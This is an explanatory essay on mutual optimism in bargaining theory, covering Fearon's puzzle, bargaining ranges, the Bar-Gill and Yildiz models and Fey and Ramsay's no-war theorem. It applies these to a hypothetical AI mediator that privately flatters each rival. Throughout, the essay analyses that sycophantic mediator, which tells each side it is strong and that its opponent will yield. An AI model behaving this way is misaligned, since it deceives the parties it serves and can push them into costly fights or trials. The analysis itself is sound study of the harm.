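# Mutual optimism as a cause of failed bargains and war, and the effect of a mediator that flatters both sides

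## How can two sides miss a deal that both would prefer to a fight?

Mutual optimism occurs when two rivals' expected gains from a fight add up to more than there is to win. Each then holds out for more than the other will give up, so no division of the stakes satisfies both. Historians and political scientists have used the idea to explain wars, and economists have used a similar idea to explain why some legal disputes end in a costly trial.

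Suppose two rivals use an AI mediator to help them settle, and it privately tells each one that its position is strong and that the other side will yield. No published study seems to have tested directly whether such a mediator makes a settlement less likely, so an answer has to start from bargaining theory and from evidence about over-confident parties in other settings.

A mediator is a third party who helps rivals reach an agreement but, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot impose one. Mediators carry proposals back and forth and often hold private sessions with each party. Privacy lets a party admit a weakness or name a figure that it would never disclose to the other side, but it also prevents each party from checking what the mediator has told the other. Human mediators commonly use these sessions to lower a party's expectations. A language model might raise them instead, because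 such models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or balance. Two rivals who each consulted the same sycophantic model privately could come away with favorable assessments that cannot both be true.

### Fearon's puzzle

Most of the theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars destroy lives and money and yet keep happening. If both sides know how destructive fighting will be, they could agree now on something close to the likely result and share what they save by not fighting. Many scholars had thought war was sufficiently explained if the leaders on each side expected to gain more from it than they lost. Fearon replied that this does not explain why the two sides could not find a bargain that both preferred.

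In his example, two players divide $100. They keep any split they agree on, but either can instead start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that this way of thinking has replaced an older one in widely used textbooks. Scholars in the older tradition explained a war by finding out what the attacker wanted. In the newer theory, war requires a conflict of interest, but that conflict is never enough by itself to cause war. A side's strength affects how good a deal it gets but does not directly affect whether war breaks out.

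So why do the deals fail? Fearon allowed three answers for rational leaders.

- **Private information, with reasons to misrepresent it.** Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by bluffing or by hiding what it has.
- **Commitment problems.** A bargain may suit both sides today, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, for example because it is growing stronger, and nobody can hold it to its word.
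- **Indivisible stakes.** Some things may not split, such as the question of which prince sits on a throne.

Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing explanation, because the parties can usually add money or link the dispute to another issue. President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Mutual optimism falls under private information, as does anything a mediator tells one party in confidence. Flattery has no obvious effect on whether a treaty will hold or whether a disputed good, such as a throne, can be shared.

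### The bargaining range

The same reasoning works for any prize, and the general version is short. The derivation here follows the lecture notes of another political scientist, Slantchev, in *National Security Strategy*. Let the prize have size 1, let A win a fight with probability p, and let the winner take everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both as fractions of the prize. What A expects from a fight is then

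p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA.

A can always choose to fight, so it will refuse any share smaller than p − cA, which is its minimum terms. By the same reasoning, B's minimum terms are 1 − p − cB. Together these add up to 1 − (cA + cB), which is less than 1 whenever fighting costs anything. After both sides get their minimum, the part of the prize left over equals their combined costs. The divisions that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range, in which A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB.

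Even a side that is certain to lose keeps a little bargaining power in this model. If p is 1, A would still settle for anything above 1 − cA, because B can impose the loss cA on A by fighting.

Costs in these formulas are fractions of the stakes. A company that will spend $100,000 on lawyers to fight over $1 million has a cost of 0.1, and the same legal bill in a dispute over $200,000 is a cost of 0.5. The model also assumes that the prize can be split in any proportion and that neither side enjoys a gamble for its own sake. Dislike of risk widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight, because it makes a sure share more attractive relative to a gamble.

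### When the two estimates do not fit together

So far both sides have shared a single estimate, p, but the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted by Fearon). According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, what struck Blainey most in three centuries of warfare was how optimistic leaders were at the start. He concluded that war is highly likely when two nations in a serious dispute over a vital issue both expect to win easily, and unlikely when neither is confident of victory. Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, reasoned similarly about wars already under way, which continue unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off. He pointed out that the two sides' estimates of their own chances need not add up to one, because each side draws on different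 sources of information.

To put this claim into the model, give each side its own number. A believes that it would win with probability pA, and B believes that it would win with probability pB. A will accept any share of at least pA − cA, and B any share of at least pB − cB. The prize can cover both demands only if they sum to no more than 1, which rearranges to

pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

The left-hand side is the pair's excess optimism. It is zero when the estimates are consistent, because the two sides' chances of winning the same fight must add up to 1. A deal exists only if excess optimism is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

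The table works this out for a few pairs of estimates, with a cost of 0.1 to each side throughout.

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Excess optimism | Minimum terms of A and B | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 and 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.55 and 0.55 | no deal, 0.10 short |
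| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.30 | no deal, 0.10 short |

If two rivals are evenly matched and know it, each will accept 0.40 of the prize rather than fight, which leaves 0.20 to share between them. If each instead puts its own chance of winning at 0.60, the only possible deal is an even split, which neither side prefers to fighting. At 0.65, still only a modest overestimate, each demands at least 0.55. Those demands add up to 1.10, more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible.

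Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the argument requires only that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning be inconsistent, meaning that they sum to more than 1. At least one side must put its chances above one half, but the other can expect to lose. A party that puts its chances at 0.40 will still turn down every offer that a rival at 0.90 is willing to make. In Fearon's account, estimates were similarly lopsided before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once.

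When both sides put their chances of winning at 0.65, the deal disappears no matter which side is wrong. A may have judged its chances correctly and B may have made the whole error, or they may have split the error between them. The outcome also depends on the costs of fighting. If fighting cost each side 0.2, the same excess optimism of 0.30 would not prevent a deal.

It therefore helps to distinguish two meanings of "mutual optimism", as Fey and Ramsay (2016) do in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*. Some writers call two rivals mutually optimistic whenever their estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1. Others, including Wittman, use the term only when no settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. Two rivals with estimates of 0.55 each and costs of 0.1 each are mutually optimistic only in the looser sense, because a settlement would still leave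 them 0.10 to share. The stricter sense determines whether a bargain is possible, and the amount by which the sum of the estimates exceeds 1 can be called "excess optimism".

Slantchev breaks excess optimism into two factors, the gap between the sides' beliefs about A's strength and the difference that strength would make in a fight. Suppose that A is either strong or weak and that neither side knows which. A strong A would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2. A is 75% sure that it is strong, while B thinks there is only a 25% chance of that. A then puts its own chances of winning at 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. B puts A's chances at 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35, and therefore its own at 0.65, which gives the pair from the table that has no deal. The gap in beliefs is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the difference in A's chances is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so excess optimism is 0.5 × 0.6 =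 0.3. A modest disagreement can therefore prevent a deal if it concerns something decisive, such as an untested weapon, while a large disagreement about something trivial will not. A mediator that privately told A how strong it was, and then told B how weak A was, would widen the gap between their beliefs.

### Why the parties do not simply compare notes

Fearon listed three ways two sides could reach conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias them, as when leaders believe their own patriotic rhetoric. The question may be so complicated that competent analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Or each side may know something the other does not. Only a difference in information is compatible with strict rationality, and scholars dispute whether even that is enough. Fey and Ramsay argue that rational parties would see through their own optimism, while Slantchev and Tarar (2011) defend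 the mechanism. Blainey himself leaned towards emotion, writing of moods with no grounding in fact. One of the causes he blamed, Fearon notes, was leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men, and a sycophantic mediator would be a yes-man to both sides.

If two sides disagree because they lack information, both would gain from sharing it and reaching a common estimate. But each also wants better terms for itself, and Fearon shows why this can make their statements uninformative. If A would ask for less whenever B announced that it was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it was true, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written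 three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Actions that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can also bring war closer. A strong side may also have a reason to look weak. In Slantchev's account, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950, marching them at night, while the United States searched for signs that it would intervene. An open deployment would probably have kept the Americans out of the North, but it might instead have led them to bomb the Chinese troops, who had no air cover. The Chinese leadership therefore chose surprise.

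An honest mediator might get around this by hearing privately what each side would never tell its rival, then steering both towards a realistic estimate without revealing the details. That would work only if the parties told the mediator the truth and believed what they heard back, and a party has much the same motive to bluff a mediator as to bluff its opponent. Still, a mediator can help two over-optimistic parties only by bringing their estimates closer together, and flattery pushes those estimates further apart.

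### Losing a deal that does exist

Two sides can fail to reach a deal even when a bargaining range exists. Fearon corrects Blainey by pointing out that they can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight if one does not know how much the other minds the losses from fighting.

In an invented example, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and both agree that each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.3, but A doesn't know which. B will therefore accept no less than 0.4 if its costs are low, or 0.2 if they are high. A makes a single offer. If it offers 0.4, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.2, B accepts if its costs are high, and A keeps 0.8. If B's costs are low, it refuses, and A ends up in a fight worth 0.4 to it. The low offer is the better gamble if A thinks B's costs are more likely than not to be high.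 Bargaining theorists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. A party can knowingly risk war even though a deal that both sides prefer is available.

The mediator's other message, that the opponent will yield, affects this choice. Suppose A first thinks there is a 40% chance that B's costs are high. A makes the generous offer, and there is no fight. If the mediator's private assurance raises that estimate to 60%, A switches to the low offer. If the original 40% was right, the chance of a fight has risen from zero to 60%, even though B has not changed and neither side has revised its estimate of who would win.

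## If a mediator flatters both sides, do the errors cancel out?

A mediator that flatters both rivals equally might seem to do no harm, because neither gains an advantage over the other. If it told only one side that its position was strong, that side would hold out for better terms and might well get them. When it flatters both, side A overestimates its own chance of winning and side B underestimates A's chance by the same amount, so the average of the two estimates doesn't change. An arbitrator who imposed that average as a settlement would reach the same result with or without the flattery.

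A mediator cannot impose the average of the two sides' estimates, though. Each side judges a deal against its own estimate, and flattering both sides equally pushes those estimates further apart.

### The middle stays put and the range narrows

Suppose the mediator raises each side's estimate of its own chances by an amount b, the tilt. A's minimum terms rise from pA − cA to pA + b − cA. B's minimum terms also rise by b, so the largest share B will let A have falls from 1 − pB + cB to 1 − pB + cB − b. These two limits are the bottom and top of the bargaining range, so its midpoint stays the same but the range narrows by 2b.

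The table applies different tilts to two rivals who each put their chances at 0.55 and would each pay 0.1 to fight.

| Tilt to A | Tilt to B | Shares for A that both accept | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| +0.06 | +0.06 | none: A wants 0.51, B will allow 0.49 | 0.02 short | – |
| +0.06 | 0 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
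| +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Flattering both sides equally does not shift the terms, but it narrows the range of possible deals. A deal is still possible with equal tilts of 0.04 but not with equal tilts of 0.06. If the mediator flatters only A, the range narrows by the size of that one tilt and the terms move a little in A's favor. If it flatters A and discourages B by the same amount, the range shifts towards A without narrowing, which is unfair to B but does not put the settlement at risk.

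In general, the bargaining range shrinks by the sum of the two tilts, and its midpoint moves by half their difference. Bar-Gill (2002) derived the same pattern for lawsuits in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism*. In his model, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' biases add up to no more than their total legal costs divided by the amount at stake. Parties with equal bargaining power settle at the midpoint of the range.

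Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning a $100,000 claim, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Without bias, the plaintiff will accept anything above $40,000, the defendant will pay anything below $60,000, and they settle at the midpoint, $50,000. If only the plaintiff overrates its chances by 0.08, its minimum rises to $48,000 and the settlement to $54,000, a gain of $4,000. If the defendant then overrates its own chances by the same amount, its maximum falls to $52,000 and the settlement returns to $50,000. The errors cancel in the price, but they shrink the range of acceptable settlements from $20,000 to $4,000. If each side overrates its chances by 0.12, the plaintiff demands at least $52,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $48,000, so they go to trial and spend $20,000 between them.

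Bar-Gill used this to explain why optimism survives among lawyers. A mildly optimistic lawyer gets better settlements than a realist, while an extreme optimist has too many cases go to trial, so competition for clients and imitation of successful colleagues should favor "cautious optimism". The advantage comes at the expense of a less optimistic opponent, so when both sides are equally biased, it disappears and only the added risk of a trial remains. Bar-Gill assumes that people do not know they are biased, which would also be true of a party that believed the mediator.

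How much a mediator can flatter both sides without preventing a settlement also depends on who pays the lawyers. When each side pays its own, the biases in this example can add up to 0.20 before there is no deal both sides would accept. When the loser pays for both, the limit in Bar-Gill's model falls to total costs divided by the sum of the stakes and the costs, or about 0.17. The limit is lower because winning is worth more under this rule, so the same mistake about the chance of winning changes a side's expected payoff by more.

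### How often the deal disappears

Whether a given tilt prevents a deal depends on how much room for agreement the parties had to begin with, which varies between disputes. Suppose, for illustration, that excess optimism is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In most disputes the two estimates are then nearly consistent, and in a few they conflict badly. Equal tilts of b add 2b to the excess optimism in every dispute, so no deal is possible wherever the original excess was greater than cA + cB − 2b. The table gives the share of disputes in which no deal is possible.

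| Tilt to each side | Costs of 0.05 each | Costs of 0.10 each | Costs of 0.20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 50% | 2% |

With costs of 0.10 each, the first 0.05 of flattery adds about 14 percentage points to the share of hopeless disputes and the second adds about 34. The second adds more because few disputes start out close to becoming hopeless, but many are close after the first 0.05. Flattering one side by 0.10 raises the share as much as flattering both by 0.05. Flattering one side and discouraging the other by the same amount leaves the share at 2%.

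These percentages are not estimates for real disputes, and they are sensitive to the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the middle column would be 16%, 31% and 50%. If parties were over-optimistic on average before they met the mediator, every figure would be higher. The table includes only disputes in which no deal exists, although parties can also fail to reach deals that do exist.

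### "The other side will yield"

The mediator's second message, that the rival will give way, can lead the listener to gamble on a lower offer, as in the earlier example where A did not know B's costs. If the message means that the rival is weaker than it looks, it also raises the listener's estimate of its own chances, so it is partly a tilt.

The usual model of this has a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar give a version in which the proposer, A, does not know how strong its rival, B, is. (Whether that counts as mutual optimism in the full sense is disputed.) B knows whether it is strong or weak. It would win a fight with probability pH if strong and with a lower probability, pL, if weak. A knows only that B is strong with probability q. If B refuses, they fight.

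A has two offers worth considering, each the least that one type of B will accept. Both types will accept the safe offer, pH − cB, but only a weak B will accept the low offer, pL − cB.

To choose between them, A weighs two possible mistakes. If B is weak, the safe offer gives away pH − pL more than A needed to give. If B is strong, the low offer leads to a fight. A strong B gets the same from that fight as it would have got from the safe offer, so the whole waste, cA + cB, comes out of A's share. The safe offer is better for A when

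q × (cA + cB) > (1 − q) × (pH − pL),

which rearranges to q > k, where

k = (pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cA + cB).

When q is below this threshold, A takes the gamble. This is the risk-return trade-off again, now over B's strength.

Suppose that a strong B would win with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.4, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. The safe offer is then 0.6 and the low offer is 0.3. A does better with the safe offer if it thinks the probability that B is strong is above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If A's estimate is 65%, it expects 0.4 from the safe offer and 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.375 from the low one, so it makes the safe offer and there is no fight. Now suppose the mediator tells A that B will yield, and A's estimate drops to 55%. The low offer then appears to be worth 0.425, so A switches to it, and B refuses if it is strong.

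If 65% was the accurate figure, the chance of war has risen from zero to 65%. A gave up certain peace for an apparent gain of 0.025, but on the accurate figure it lost 0.025. There was always room for a deal, since even at 55% A values a fight at only about 0.34 and would rather give a strong B its 0.6 than fight.

The same ten-point drop would not change the offer of a proposer who began at 90%, because 80% is still well above the threshold, or of one who began at 50%, who was already making the low offer. So a mediator could flatter many proposers without any visible result and still cause a war by flattering the next one. The effect is smoother across many disputes. If proposers' beliefs were accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 18% of disputes would end in a fight without the mediator. A ten-point drop for every proposer would raise that to 24.5%.

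The threshold also depends on there being only two types of rival. Slantchev and Tarar work out a case with three types, who would win with probability 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. A then has three sensible offers and switches to lower ones as it grows more confident, so flattery can change its behavior at more than one point. If the rival's type varies continuously, A's offer does too, and even slight flattery changes it.

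A second invented example shows the continuous case, this time with A unsure how much B minds the losses. Both sides agree that each has an even chance of winning. Fighting costs A 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. If A offers 0.5 − d, B refuses when its cost is below d, which happens with probability d/m. A's expected payoff is

(1 − d/m) × (0.5 + d) + (d/m) × (0.5 − 0.1),

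and it is largest when d = (m − 0.1)/2. If m is 0.3, A offers 0.4 and B refuses one time in three. If the mediator persuades A that m is 0.4, A offers 0.35. B's real costs have not changed, and it now refuses half the time.

Flattering B as well adds a separate danger, which is that B may reject an offer A thinks is safe. In the earlier example, A thinks there is a 65% chance that B is strong and offers 0.6, which is safe only because it matches what a strong B would get by fighting. If the mediator has privately persuaded a strong B that its chance of winning is 0.75 instead of 0.7, B's minimum rises to 0.65 and it rejects the offer. A would have conceded up to 0.8 to a strong B, but it had no reason to think 0.6 was too little. A cautious proposer might add a margin for error, but it would have to guess how far the mediator had raised B's minimum.

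Two sides can agree about which of them is stronger and still each expect the other to yield. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models two rounds of bargaining between a strong country and a weak one. Each is unsure of the other's capabilities and of its resolve, meaning its tolerance for wartime losses. The strong country opens with a harsh offer, hoping that its rival will collapse in the first battle and that it will not have to concede anything more. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that battle and find that its opponent has tired of the war. This happens only if a weak country's prospects depend more on capabilities than on resolve, and the reverse is true for a strong one. A mediator could tell the strong side that its rival cannot hold out and the weak side that its rival will tire of fighting, and both messages would sound plausible.

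Russian leaders held such a belief in 1903. According to Fearon, the Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a waste of resources in the wrong place. But they were convinced that Japan would not dare to attack, so they made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria.

All the offer models here let only one side make an offer. But Slantchev and Tarar note that when neither side has all the bargaining power, a model can have several equilibria, and in some of them nobody takes the gamble. In such models, a false belief that the rival will yield makes a fight possible but does not always produce one.

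### Telling a party that fighting is cheap

A mediator can also flatter a party about the cost of a fight, for instance by saying that the trial will be short or that the party can easily afford it. If each side comes to think that fighting will cost it 0.06 less, each side's minimum terms rise by 0.06 and the range narrows by 0.12, just as it would with tilts of 0.06. The two rivals at 0.55 would again be 0.02 short of a deal.

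This kind of flattery has a limit, because a party cannot reasonably think that fighting costs less than nothing. If the two sides' estimates of winning are consistent, talking down the costs can shrink the bargaining range almost to nothing but cannot eliminate it. The narrower range can, however, absorb less excess optimism from other sources.

It also makes the low offer more tempting. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, suppose the mediator says nothing about B, so A keeps its 65% estimate that B is strong, but the mediator convinces A that fighting would cost it 0.05 instead of 0.1. The threshold rises to 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67, so A switches to the low offer.

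Inflating a party's estimate of the award has a similar effect. Suppose the plaintiff with the $100,000 claim becomes convinced that a court would award $150,000. Both parties still agree that the chances are even, but the plaintiff's minimum is now $65,000 and the defendant will pay at most $60,000.

### When the parties can keep talking

A party that refuses one offer can often wait for another, but delay usually hurts it, so flattered parties may still settle eventually. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has found that whether they do depends on what they are optimistic about.

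Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, studies parties who are optimistic about their bargaining power, which in his model means the chance to make the next offer. Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar that shrinks to 60 cents if they wait a day and is worthless after that. Each is certain that it will make tomorrow's offer and, since tomorrow is the last chance, that it will then take all 60 cents. Neither will accept less than 60 cents today, so they cannot agree on how to split the dollar.

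If the parties have four days instead of two, with the value falling by the same proportion each day, they agree on the first day. They would not agree on the third day, because each would be sure of taking everything on the fourth. On the second day, each therefore expects that refusing an offer means waiting until the fourth, when only 36% of the second-day value will remain. Whoever makes the offer on the second day can therefore keep at most 64% of that day's value, or about 38 cents of the original dollar. On the first day, the dollar is more than enough to give both parties 38 cents.

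Yildiz proved a general version of this result. If both parties know that they will both stay optimistic about their bargaining power for long enough, they settle immediately. A mediator who tells each side "you will be able to dictate terms later" could therefore be harmless if the optimism lasted.

Yildiz's result offers little reassurance about a private mediator because it depends on two conditions. First, the optimism must be about shares in a future agreement. Parties who are optimistic about an alternative to agreement, such as a war or a trial, may wait to take it. Second, each party must know the other's beliefs, but in private sessions neither hears what the mediator has told the other. Yildiz expects that parties who did not know each other's beliefs would try to build a reputation for optimism, which could cause delay.

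Delay also becomes likely when a party expects events to prove its opponent wrong. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that two sides who are each sure of their case may see little point in settling before the other has learned the truth. In a review of this research, *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2011) adds that optimistic parties tend to put off agreement until the last moment when a deadline is near. Li and Wong (2009), in *Optimism and Bargaining Inefficiency*, study optimism about what each side would receive while there is no agreement, which is closer to the flattery at issue here. They find that if this optimism is strong but not very durable, the parties wait until the uncertainty has been fully resolved.

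Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, apply the idea to lawsuits in which decisive evidence might turn up before the trial. The parties wait as long as the gain they jointly expect from the evidence exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose such evidence has a 2% chance of appearing on any given day, the parties would settle for $100,000 if it favored the plaintiff, and each day of waiting costs them $300 between them. (These figures are invented, and they hold the settlement amount fixed, although in the full model it changes as the trial approaches.) With excess optimism of 0.10, waiting a day seems worth 0.02 × 0.10 × $100,000 = $200, so they settle. If a mediator makes each side more optimistic by 0.05, the excess rises to 0.20 and waiting a day seems worth $400, so they wait.

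In their model, the parties can settle immediately if their optimism is low, settle at the deadline if it is intermediate, and, if it is high, go to trial unless the evidence arrives first. A mediator's flattery could therefore harm the parties even if they still settled, by delaying the settlement and increasing their legal fees.

### When flattery does no harm, or helps

High costs are the simplest protection. With costs of 0.20 each, even tilts of 0.10 left only 2% of the illustrative disputes without a possible deal. Excess optimism is at most 1, when both sides are certain of victory. Slantchev observes that if the two sides' costs add up to more than 1, no amount of mutual optimism can remove the bargaining range. This holds only if the mediator does not also make the costs seem lower.

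Slantchev points out a related case, in which a disagreement about which side is stronger matters so little that one division would suit both sides whoever was right. Suppose a strong B would win with probability 0.55 and a weak B with probability 0.45, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both sides then prefer a share of 0.5 for B to fighting, whichever type B is. Flattery about B's strength cannot remove that deal, but it can lead A to gamble for a better one, though only if A thinks the chance that B is strong is below one third.

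Parties that begin too pessimistic have a wider range of deals that both would accept. If two evenly matched rivals each put their chances at 0.45, their minimum terms are 0.35 each and the range is 0.30 wide. Raising each estimate by 0.05 would correct both and still leave a range of 0.20. In this model the correction does not make agreement more likely, since a deal was already available, but it can make the terms fairer if only one side was too pessimistic. Suppose that A thinks its chances are 0.35 when they are really 0.5, and that B judges its own correctly. The midpoint of the range gives A about 0.43, and raising A's estimate by 0.15 brings A's share to 0.50.

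Flattery is more likely to prevent a fight that one side would start out of fear. In a preventive war, a commitment problem leads a declining side to attack now because it expects worse terms later. Debs cites the political scientist Robert Powell's condition that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and a war this year would decide who takes both. A would win with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.3 next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A. In peace, B can concede all of this year's prize, but next year it will concede no more than 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. That gives A 1.4 at most, so it attacks, although the two sides agree on every number. If the mediator persuaded A that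 it would still have a 0.7 chance next year, A would expect up to 1.8 from peace and could accept a deal.

For this to work, the mediator has to flatter A about its future, because telling A that it is even stronger now makes attacking now look better. If A still believes the false reassurance next year, it will demand at least 0.6 of the prize while B, judging its own chances correctly, also demands 0.6. The mediator would then have postponed the war by a year.

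A mediator can also praise each side's good faith to the other, instead of telling each that its rival is weak. Suppose that fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, that each thinks the other will honor a settlement with probability h, and that a party whose rival breaks the settlement ends up with nothing. Each then needs a promised share of at least 0.4/h. If h is 0.6, both demand about 0.67 and no deal is possible. If the mediator raises h to 0.9, each will accept about 0.44 and a settlement is possible. This kind of flattery widens the range of settlements both sides will accept, but false praise would expose a party to losing everything if its rival broke the deal.

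The mediator's wording matters because a party may take praise of its rival's goodwill as a sign of weakness. Telling a party that its rival will keep its word makes any given settlement worth more to it. But if the mediator says the rival is eager to settle, the party may decide to offer less, and the risk is then the same as if the mediator had said the rival would yield.

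## Would rational parties see through their own optimism?

The calculations so far assume that each party treats its own estimate as final. A side that put its chances of winning at 0.65 held out for at least 0.55 of the prize and did not ask why its rival held out for just as much. But a rival that is ready to fight probably has its reasons, and a careful party would want to allow for them before fighting. Fey and Ramsay argue that once rational parties do this, mutual optimism cannot lead them into war. If everyone reasoned this way, a mediator's flattery would be much less dangerous than these calculations imply.

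### A bet on two dice

Fey and Ramsay start with a game of chance. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. They then announce at the same moment whether they want to play. If both agree, the higher roll gains 1, the lower roll loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, both get zero.

At first sight, Alice should play if she rolls a 4 or higher. A 4 beats three of Bob's possible rolls, ties with one and loses to two, so the bet seems to be worth 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 before the fee. With a 3, it seems to be worth −1/6. The same goes for Bob. If both roll a 5, each estimates their own chance of winning at 0.75, counting a tie as half a win, so their excess optimism is 0.50 and both want to play.

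Alice's decision only matters, though, if Bob also agrees to play, and he won't do that with a 3 or lower. So if the game goes ahead, Bob has at least a 4, and Alice can at best tie with a 4. She should decline with a 4, and so should he. But then a 5 is the lowest roll that anyone plays, and the same argument applies to it.

| Rolls that Bob would still play | Alice's lowest playable roll | How it does against them | Worth before the fee |
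|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | ties one time in three, otherwise loses | −2/3 |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | ties half the time, otherwise loses | −1/2 |
| 6 | 6 | always ties | 0 |

By the last row, Alice and Bob would each play only with a 6. If they played, they would tie and each lose the fee. So neither plays, whatever they roll and however small the fee.

For two countries, the private roll corresponds to a confidential report on the quality of the troops or the reliability of an ally. East may get an excellent report and think it will win. If West is also prepared to fight, East should conclude that West's report was excellent too, and lower its estimate of its own chances.

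### From dice to war

Fey and Ramsay's first theorem extends this reasoning to a large class of conflicts. It rests on five assumptions.

- The two sides have a common prior, so they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.
- Each side works out correctly what its own information implies.
- War is a public event, meaning that when it is about to happen, both sides know it.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either can choose a settlement instead, and the terms do not depend on which of them chose it.
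- War costs each side something, while a settlement wastes nothing.

Under these assumptions, war does not occur in any equilibrium, that is, any pair of strategies that are each the best reply to the other. The settlement could be any division, including an even split or one that varies with the true balance of strength.

The proof takes all the situations in which the two sides would go to war and averages over them. In each one, A stands firm only if its chance of winning, given what it knows, exceeds its share of the settlement by at least its cost of fighting. Because war is public, A always knows whether it is in one of these situations, so the same must hold on average across the whole set:

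A's average chance of winning ≥ A's average share + A's average cost.

The same is true of B. Now add the two inequalities together. In every situation the true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares, which leaves

1 ≥ 1 + (average costs of A and B).

That is impossible if war costs anything. The two sides' estimates can add up to more than 1 in a particular situation, as when Alice and Bob both roll a 5. But their sum cannot average more than 1 across all the situations in which both sides would knowingly fight.

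Economists had found similar results about opinions and trade. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree": if each knows the other's estimate of some probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. The "no-trade" theorems apply this idea to markets, showing that two rational traders cannot both knowingly expect to profit from exchanging a risky asset, because the seller's willingness to sell suggests to the buyer that the asset is worth less. Those theorems assume that a trader who declines keeps something of fixed value, while Fey and Ramsay allow the value of peace to be uncertain as well.

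### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar accept the proof but reject the assumption that either side can prevent a war by choosing a settlement. They illustrate the problem with an example that involves no uncertainty. Two states have equal chances of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.25 by fighting whether or not it won, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement on offer gives 0.80 to one state and 0.20 to the other. The second state would rather fight, and in a real crisis it would either do so or extract a better offer. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the first state chooses to negotiate, and the second must accept 0.20. The rules of the game prevent war here without either state inferring anything from the other's behavior.

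Fey and Ramsay described their result in terms of a hotline. If two countries know that they are about to fight and can still talk, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar tested this idea by building a bargaining game in which the satisfied state can always prolong the talks after its offer is refused. War never occurs in their game, but the satisfied state never concedes anything either. It can keep making unacceptable offers forever because its rival cannot attack without its consent. They conclude that a peace agreement in any sensible model must give both sides at least as much as they expect from war.

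The same objection applies to lawsuits. A defendant cannot end a case by declining to go to court. It has to offer the plaintiff enough to drop the claim, and that amount depends on what the plaintiff believes.

Slantchev and Tarar also question whether rivals in a crisis can learn from each other as easily as Alice and Bob do. They compare agreeing to fight with shaking hands on a trade. A trader with a poor asset to bet on gains nothing by offering to shake, so the offer is a reliable sign of confidence. But as Fearon pointed out, a weak state in a crisis has a reason to bluff, so a show of readiness to fight reveals much less.

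In their account, optimism leads to war by prompting two kinds of risky behavior. In the risk-return trade-off, a confident proposer gambles on a low offer. In costly signaling, a side that thinks its opponent is overconfident risks war to prove its own strength.

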